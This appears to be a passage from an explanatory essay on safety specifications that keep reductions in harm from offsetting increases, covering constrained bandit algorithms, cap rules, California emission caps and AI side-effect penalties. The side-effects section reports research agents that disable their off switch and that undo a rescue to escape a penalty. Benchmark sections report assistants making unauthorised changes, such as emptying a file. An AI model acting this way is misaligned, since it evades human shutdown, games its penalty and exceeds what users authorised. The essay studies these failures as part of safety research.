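Pandit and colleagues prove that the cancellation-free violation is at most proportional to √(KTR), where R is the total error of the regression. The regret, also without cancellation, is at most proportional to the same quantity divided by δ, the amount by which some policy can stay below the budget. The proof assumes that the regression can represent the true loss and cost functions. The algorithm also needs the frequency of each context, and either δ or another bound on the weight that the best policy requires.

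Pandit and colleagues compared the algorithm with a primal–dual method and with a "virtual queue" method by Sarkar and Sinha, which also bases its weight on the accumulated signed excess. They used two simulators:

| | Quadrotor | Building |
|---|---|---|
| Choice in each episode | one of 6 flight controllers | one of 8 thermostat schedules |
| Context | start position and payload, from 600 start states | weather forecast, from 180 days |
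| Loss | tracking error | energy use |
| Cost | overshoot above the target height | hours outside 21–25.5 °C, times degrees |
| Average budget | 1.75 cm | 10 degree-hours a day |
| Episodes | 200,000 | 50,000 |

Meeting each budget required a trade-off. The policy with the lowest loss would overshoot by about 2.0 cm on the quadrotor, and the policy with the lowest energy use would cause about 34.9 degree-hours of discomfort a day.

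Over ten runs, the new algorithm's cancellation-free violation was 6 to 9 times lower than the other methods'. On the quadrotor, it also had the lowest regret, at 57, compared with 94 for the primal–dual method and 88 for the virtual queue. In the building, the three methods had similar regret at first, and the new algorithm had the lowest from about episode 7,000.

The regret differences are small in practical terms. The best policy on the quadrotor has a loss of about 0.1245 per episode, or 24,900 over the whole run, so even a regret of 94 adds less than 0.4%. The difference in violation matters much more, but the regret comparison does show that the new algorithm didn't reduce violation by giving up performance.

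Only part of the improvement comes from removing the swings. The other methods start with a weight of zero, so they exceed the budget until the weight has grown. On the quadrotor, this took about 10,000 episodes and accounted for more than half of their violation, while the new algorithm settled within 1,000 episodes. Even after this initial period, the other methods' weights varied about three times as much as the new algorithm's, and their policies crossed the budget about 4 times as often on the quadrotor and 9 times as often in the building.

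The maximum weight has to be high enough to keep harm within the budget. When Pandit and colleagues set it to 0.1 in the building, below the 0.31 that the best policy requires, discomfort stayed near 29 degree-hours a day for the whole run, almost three times the budget. With maximums of 5 or more, harm settled at the budget in both simulators. Tight budgets also made learning harder. On the quadrotor, regret after 20,000 episodes was 2 with a budget of 2 cm and 104 with a budget of 0.5 cm.

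Pandit and colleagues leave the extension to full reinforcement learning for future work. It may be difficult because actions in that setting also affect which states the system reaches, and so which costs it can learn about.

### Offsets within a single episode

Taking the positive part of each episode's excess stops episodes from offsetting one another, but in the main version of Pandit and colleagues' algorithm, each episode's cost is itself an average over contexts. Suppose half of the quadrotor's flights carry a heavy payload and overshoot by 3 cm, while the other half carry a light one and overshoot by 0.5 cm. The average is exactly 1.75 cm, which is within the budget, so the cancellation-free violation is zero in every round even though every heavy flight is far over the budget. If different people are at risk in different contexts, this transfers harm between groups.

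Pandit and colleagues also give a version that applies the budget to each context separately. The algorithm is the same, except that it sets the weight from the estimated cost in the current context. The violation and regret bounds grow at the same rates. This version no longer requires the frequency of each context, and its bounds hold even if an adversary chooses the contexts.

The per-context guarantee requires every context to have some choice of controllers that stays below the budget by at least δ. Pandit and colleagues expect a known safe fallback controller to provide this in most control problems. If one payload is so heavy that every controller overshoots by 2 cm, the guarantee fails for a budget of 1.75 cm, while the average version can still work. Regret is also now measured against the best policy that meets the budget in every context, which may perform worse than the best policy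 that meets it on average.

Steps within an episode can offset each other too. Two steps with costs of 0.9 and 0.1 meet a limit of 1 on the episode's total, but the first exceeds a per-step limit of 0.5 by 0.4. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) counts the excess at each step separately. It defines an action as safe only if its average cost is within the limit and it can lead only to states from which the system can continue safely. The paper's algorithm requires that a safe policy exist from the starting state, but the policy doesn't have to be known. The algorithm's violation over T episodes grows no faster than √T.

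A limit on every step can be too strict. Kitamura and colleagues give the example of a drone, which can safely use a lot of power for a short time as long as it doesn't drain its battery. Steps that use little power make up for steps that use a lot, because only the total matters. Steps with a low risk of collision don't make up for risky ones in the same way, so a drone might need an energy limit for each flight and a collision-risk limit for each step.

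Even a separate limit for every context and step applies to an expected cost, so lucky outcomes can still offset unlucky ones. The delivery robot's best safe policy chooses a route at random in each episode, with an expected cost of exactly 5, so it has zero violation in every episode. But half of its trips still have a cost of 8, about as many as when it alternated between the routes. Each trip now carries the same risk before it starts, which is fairer to the people along the way if different people are exposed on different trips.

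Pandit and colleagues mention a stricter measure that takes the positive part of each action's excess before averaging. The fast route exceeds the limit by 3, so the random policy's average excess by this measure is 1.5 per trip. Only a robot that always takes the slow route has an excess of zero, and its reward is 6 instead of 8.

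## Specifications that prevent cancellation

A specification can stop reductions from offsetting increases by taking the positive part of each term before adding. It can also limit each part separately, count changes in both directions, or restrict how much credit is given for an improvement. All of these methods protect individual parts better than a plain net cap, but most also forbid some actions that people would want.

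### Four rules

As before, dᵢ is the change in harm in part i from the baseline.

A *cap on each part* requires dᵢ ≤ c for every i. Pandit and colleagues use this kind of rule when they set a separate budget for each flight context. The verifier must prove either one inequality per part or a single inequality for the largest change. Like any limit on the largest term, the cap only weakly limits the total. It also forbids any action that raises harm in one part by even slightly more than c, however much harm it prevents elsewhere.

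A *gross cap* requires d₁⁺ + d₂⁺ + … + dₙ⁺ ≤ B. Harm can then rise by at most B in any part or group of parts, and an action that only reduces harm always passes. But the cap can forbid an action that harms many people slightly. If a new flight path harms each of a million residents by 0.001 units, gross harm is 1,000 units.

Imprecise proofs are also a bigger problem for a gross cap than for a cap on each part. If the verifier can establish each change only to within e units, it has to allow for all n parts being e units worse than estimated, which can add n × e to the sum. With 10,000 parts and an e of 0.01, the allowance is 100 units, which could be enough to forbid an action that changes nothing. Under a cap on each part, the allowance is only 0.01 units for each part.

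An *absolute cap* requires |d₁| + |d₂| + … + |dₙ| ≤ B. No part can get worse by more than B, and nobody has to decide which direction of change is harmful. But the cap also forbids large improvements, so the verifier has to prove that no part improves too much. If the verifier also proves that the net change is at most N, gross harm is at most (B + N)/2, because gross harm is half the sum of the total variation and the net change.

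A *net cap with a floor* requires d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ ≤ B and a proof that each dⱼ is at least −mⱼ. Harm in part i can then rise by at most B + M, where M is the sum of the other parts' mⱼ. The verifier can prove the cap itself from the total alone, which helps if the world model predicts a city's total harm better than how that harm is distributed. If each mⱼ is the baseline harm in part j, the floor forbids no improvement, but M can be very large. A stricter floor forbids any action that reduces harm in any part j by more than mⱼ.

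They can avoid this by limiting the credit for an improvement and not the improvement itself. The requirement becomes

max(d₁, −m₁) + max(d₂, −m₂) + … + max(dₙ, −mₙ) ≤ B,

which gives the same guarantee of B + M. If every mⱼ is zero, this is the gross cap, and if there is no limit on credit, it is the plain net cap. The drafters can therefore choose any amount of offsetting in between.

### The rules in the four districts

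The changes in the four districts are +8, −7, +1 and −1. With a limit of 5 units, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Figure for the action | Result | Largest possible rise in one district | Largest possible gross harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on each district | 8 | fails | 5 | 20 |
| Gross cap | 9 | fails | 5 | 5 |
| Absolute cap | 17 | fails | 5 | 5 |
| Net cap, floor of −10 | 1 | passes | 35 | 35 |
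| Net cap, credit of at most 2 per district | 6 | fails | 11 | 11 |

The floor of −10 holds automatically because each district starts with 10 units. If credit is capped at 2 units per district, B's improvement of 7 counts as only 2, so the total is 8 − 2 + 1 − 1 = 6.

The same limit is stricter under some rules than others. An action that adds 2 units of harm to every district meets the cap on each district but fails the others, because the changes add up to 8. An action that lowers harm in B by 7 units and changes nothing else fails only the absolute cap. Raising the gross cap's limit to 9 would allow the original action, but it would also allow a rise of 9 units in one district with no improvement anywhere.

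### A limit on what the cells hide

None of the four rules can detect cancellation inside a cell. If harm rises by 8 units on one side of district C and falls by 7 on the other, all four use the net change of +1.

A limit on how sharply harm varies restricts how much can cancel. Suppose that the density of the change in harm differs by at most L per unit of distance. Let d, without a subscript, be the diameter of a cell, meaning the greatest distance between any two points in it, and let v be its volume. The coarse figure hides the smaller of the cell's increases and reductions. If the density has the same sign throughout the cell, this is zero. Otherwise the density is zero or less at some point in the cell. Every other point is within d of it, so the density cannot exceed L × d anywhere, and the increases in the cell total at most L × d × v. Adding up the cells, with V as the total volume,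 gives

true gross harm − coarse sum of positive parts ≤ L × d × V.

With L = 2, d = 0.01 and V = 1, the gap is at most 0.02. A verifier can therefore prove a gross cap of B by showing that the coarse sum is at most B − 0.02.

A more careful argument reduces the limit on the gap to a quarter of its size. If a is the highest density in the cell and −b the lowest, then a + b ≤ L × d. If the density is positive in a volume p and not positive in the remaining volume q, the hidden amount is at most the smaller of a × p and b × q. The smaller of two numbers is at most the square root of their product, which here is at most (L × d/2) × (v/2), or L × d × v/4. The gap in the example is therefore at most 0.005. This extends the limit for the one-dimensional street to cells of any shape.

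Smaller cells reduce the gap but make the model larger. Covering a square of area 1 with square cells of diameter 0.01 takes 20,000 cells, and filling a cube of volume 1 with cubes of that diameter takes about 5.2 million. Halving the diameter multiplies the number of cells by four in the square and by eight in the cube.

The value of L also needs justification, which coarse data cannot provide because they contain no information about variation within a cell. Smoothness is implausible for harm to individuals, as with the neighbours in one building, or across sharp boundaries, such as a closed window between a smoky street and a clean room. Distance may not mean anything for bank accounts or computer files. In such cases, bounding the increases within each cell requires a model of what happens there.

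### Caps on individual plants in California

A cap on each part restricts trading, which is how a pollution market saves money. Burtraw and Roy estimated the effect of such caps in *How Would Facility-Specific Emissions Caps Affect the California Carbon Market?* California's environmental justice advisory committee had recommended that emissions at every regulated facility in a disadvantaged community fall at least as fast as the state average. In 2019, 166 of the 284 regulated facilities were in such communities.

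Burtraw and Roy modelled this as a limit on each of these facilities that falls at the same yearly rate as the statewide cap. A facility would still need an allowance for every ton, so it would save money by cutting emissions below its own limit. If the limits had applied from 2013 to 2020 and nothing else had changed, greenhouse gas emissions would have been 29.3 million tons lower, which is 3.6% of the emissions from industrial facilities and power plants. If each facility's pollutants had stayed in proportion to its greenhouse gas emissions, nitrogen oxides would have been 2.3% lower and sulfur oxides 2.2% lower.

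The emissions avoided by those cuts could reappear elsewhere, because other facilities could use the spare allowances. These could include facilities in disadvantaged communities that would otherwise have cut more than their limits required. To prevent this, the committee proposed that the state also withdraw allowances. Burtraw and Roy put the necessary amount at about 2 million tons a year, or 0.72% of the supply for 2024. In their market model, this raises the price of an allowance by 3.3% in 2027–2029, or not at all if the price is already at the legal minimum.

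This suggests that protecting each plant's neighbours would barely disturb the market, but the estimate may leave out the main cost. The model reduces the supply of allowances across the whole market, but does not calculate what a particular refinery would pay to meet its own limit once it could no longer buy extra allowances. Burtraw and Roy also did not specifically analyse industries whose emissions are hard to reduce, where a plant might have to cut production or lose business to plants outside the state.

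The cost also depends on how strict the limits are. As a group, plants that receive free allowances emit 147% of what those allowances cover. Limiting them to their free allowances would therefore require them to cut emissions by nearly a third.

Most of the benefit would be local. The Los Angeles area would have cut emissions by more than the other 18 affected counties combined, with the largest cut at a refinery in densely populated Carson. Figures for small areas can miss such plants because, as Burtraw and Roy note, when one facility closes, its census tract can appear to be ahead of the statewide cap even if another facility there is behind. A limit on each facility would apply to the one that is behind, but it would cap greenhouse gases, not the pollutants that harm people nearby.

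### Side-effect penalties

AI researchers had to choose between gross and absolute measures when they tried to stop systems from doing damage nobody had thought to forbid, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. Their method reduces the system's reward by a penalty for changing the environment. The penalty is not a cap, because a large enough reward can outweigh it, but the experiments show how the two measures behave.

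Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a gross measure. Let R(x; s) be a number between 0 and 1 for how easily the system can get from state x to state s. *Relative reachability* is the average, over all states s, of

max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

The parts here are the states that the system could still bring about. Breaking a vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, and making other states reachable does not reduce the penalty for losing them.

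*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed an absolute measure called *attainable utility preservation*. It gives the system a set of extra goals, which can be random, and adds up the absolute changes in how well the system could achieve each one. Gains count as much as losses because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the system from disabling its off switch. Suppose that people will switch the system off if it does nothing, which would reduce its ability to achieve a goal to 0, and that its ability will be 5 if it disables the switch. The penalty for disabling the switch is max(0 − 5, 0) = 0 if only losses count, and |0 − 5| = 5 under the absolute measure.

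Turner and colleagues tested variants of both measures in small grid worlds. In one, the system could disable its off switch. In another, it earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and could then put it back on the belt. The variants differed in which changes they penalised and in whether the baseline was inaction at the current step or inaction from the start.

| Measure | Baseline | Changes penalised | Leaves the switch alone | Leaves the vase safe |
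|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility preservation | nothing at this step | gains and losses | yes | yes |
| Loss-only variant | nothing at this step | losses | no | yes |
| Never-acted variant | never having acted | gains and losses | yes | no |
| Relative reachability | never having acted | losses | no | no |

The two failures have different causes. The systems that counted only losses disabled the switch. The systems with the never-acted baseline put the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward, because it would have broken without them and they were penalized for as long as it stayed intact.

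Krakovna and colleagues also found that systems using the never-acted baseline disabled the switch if they counted only losses, but not if they counted absolute changes. With the starting state as the baseline, none disabled it. However, that baseline led some systems to take sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because eating it was irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalising gains as well as losses can do more to stop a system from making desirable changes than penalising losses alone.

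The off-switch failure happened because the loss-only penalty counted the system's increased power as an improvement, when its designers would have considered it a danger. Cancellation did not cause it. A gross cap therefore works only if the drafters correctly decide which changes are harms. Drafters don't have to make that decision with an absolute cap, but it penalises good changes too.

Later experiments confirmed that this can reduce reward. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The system had to create or remove some patterns without disturbing green ones. With a single automatically generated extra goal, attainable utility preservation worked best on a task where new cells appeared at random. There it caused 39% of the side effects of a system without a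 penalty and earned 111% of the reward. On another task it prevented only a quarter of the side effects, and on a third it prevented 37% but earned less reward.

A simpler absolute measure, which penalised every difference from the starting grid, protected the green patterns well when little else changed. But on the task where new cells appeared at random, the system usually earned no reward. Attainable utility preservation also failed when the penalty was too strong, because the system stopped moving.

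An absolute measure can favour the more harmful of two actions. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and receives a penalty for each kilogram of waste. The system may choose to release a small amount of poison rather than a larger amount of oxygen. Increasing the penalty doesn't solve this, because it never makes the system prefer releasing the oxygen and eventually makes it shut down the plant.

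*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) treats these penalties as a response to delay. If a system will learn its true objective only later, it should keep the ability to achieve many plausible objectives until then. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) ranks low impact fourth of five objectives, after deference to humans, preserving access to the off switch, and truthfulness, but ahead of the task. Their weights are far enough apart that success at the task cannot make up for failures on the other four. Nayebi proves that, in a one-round model, the best policy waits for human approval and leaves access to the switch unchanged.

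These methods still do not measure harm to people. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that both attainable utility preservation and a related method protect the agent's own options. A system could keep all its options open and still injure someone. The paper instead puts a constraint on harm to others first and lets the system pursue its objective within it.

### A vaccine that harms a few people

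The main objection to banning offsets is that some offsets seem right. Suppose that vaccinating a million people would save 1,000 lives but kill 2 people who would otherwise have survived. Gross harm is 2 deaths, so the programme would violate a gross cap of 1, as well as any per-person cap that rules out death. The absolute total is 1,002, almost all of it from lives saved. Net harm is −998, well below a net cap of zero.

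Raising the gross cap to 2 would allow the vaccine, but it would also allow a programme that killed 2 people and saved nobody. A net cap of zero would forbid that programme, but it would allow one that killed 999 people to save 1,000.

Lindner and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI systems. A system that found a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost should use it, but a penalty on all impact would discourage this. They also distinguish useful offsets from harmful ones. In one example, an agent leaves the house to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the front door stays open. Closing the door is a useful offset because it prevents damage that the agent's own action would have caused. In another example, an agent whose task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt then puts it back, which is a harmful offset because it undoes the purpose of the task. A specification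 that counts only harm that actually occurs can easily allow the agent to close the door, because the vase never breaks.

The vaccine does kill some people, but the objection is much weaker if the specification limits each person's risk as the world model estimates it in advance. If nobody can predict who will react badly, everyone's risk of death falls from 1,000 in a million to 2 in a million. No local term is positive, so even a gross cap of zero allows the programme.

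Suppose instead that the model can identify 1,000 people with an allergy who account for both vaccine deaths. The disease would kill one of them on average and the vaccine kills two, so vaccination doubles their risk and a gross cap of zero forbids it. The programme could leave them out and still save 999 lives, so in this case the rule improves the programme.

If some people must lose for others to gain, drafters could permit only *declared exchanges*. They would list in advance which benefit may offset which harm, and up to what amount. A gross cap would apply to everything else. RECLAIM, an older Californian pollution market, had a simple rule of this type. According to Burtraw and Roy, it divided its area into two zones and let allowances move between them in only one direction, to account for how pollution usually travels.

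*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) applies a similar principle to AI assistants that handle email, calendars and support tickets. For each of its 201 tasks, the benchmark lists the changes the user has authorised. Apart from minor bookkeeping, any other change counts as collateral damage, even if the assistant completes the task. For example, an assistant asked to answer a customer's email may not comment on a linked internal ticket. Eleven models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. The second figure falls to 4.1% without the ambiguous tasks, in which the assistant should have asked a question before acting. The benchmark checks whether a change was authorised, not whether it did harm, so a helpful comment on the ticket counts the same as a harmful one.

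*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents separately for task success and for a specific harm. In one task, the agent has to merge two files with a script that can run repeatedly without adding the same lines twice. The agent does this by emptying the second file, which the user never asked it to change. The agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the harm. Chen and colleagues chose tasks in which another agent had already caused the harm, so these figures do not measure how often it happens in ordinary work.

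Nobody can foresee every case, so a list of permitted exchanges will be incomplete, which is a problem that totals were supposed to solve. But while a system may cause a harm that drafters forgot to forbid, it has to wait for approval before making a beneficial exchange that they forgot to permit. In an emergency, that delay could itself cause deaths, but forgetting to permit an exchange seems the safer kind of mistake for a powerful AI system.

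Another reply is to keep offsets but give harm more weight, as the harm-penalized utility does. With a weight of w, the requirement is

w × gross harm − total reductions ≤ B.

With a weight of 100 and a limit of zero, the vaccine scores 200 − 1,000 = −800 and passes. The weight also lowers the limit on how much harm can rise in any one part. In the four districts, a net cap of 1 lets harm in A rise by 31 units if harm elsewhere falls to zero. With a weight of 10, it can rise by at most (1 + 30)/10 = 3.1 units. But as with that penalty, the permitted harm grows with the available benefit, so drafters who want a fixed limit also need a gross cap.

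A specification could also let a benefit offset a harm only when both fall on the same person and that person consents. A patient's lower risk from the disease could then offset the same patient's risk from the vaccine, but other people's survival could not. This prevents the system from transferring harm between people, and it resembles the way adults usually consent to medical treatment. Young children and unconscious patients cannot consent, so someone has to decide for them. If the AI system explains the risks, the specification also has to require an accurate explanation, because a persuasive system could get people to accept a bad exchange.

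The rule is also too strict for vaccines that people take mainly to protect others. Suppose a disease is nearly harmless to the young, and vaccination protects older relatives but raises a young adult's risk of death from 1 in a million to 2 in a million. Even if the young adult agrees, the rule counts the extra risk in full because the benefit goes to someone else. Across a million young adults, the extra risk amounts to one expected death, and a strict gross cap would forbid the programme unless the drafters had declared the exchange in advance.
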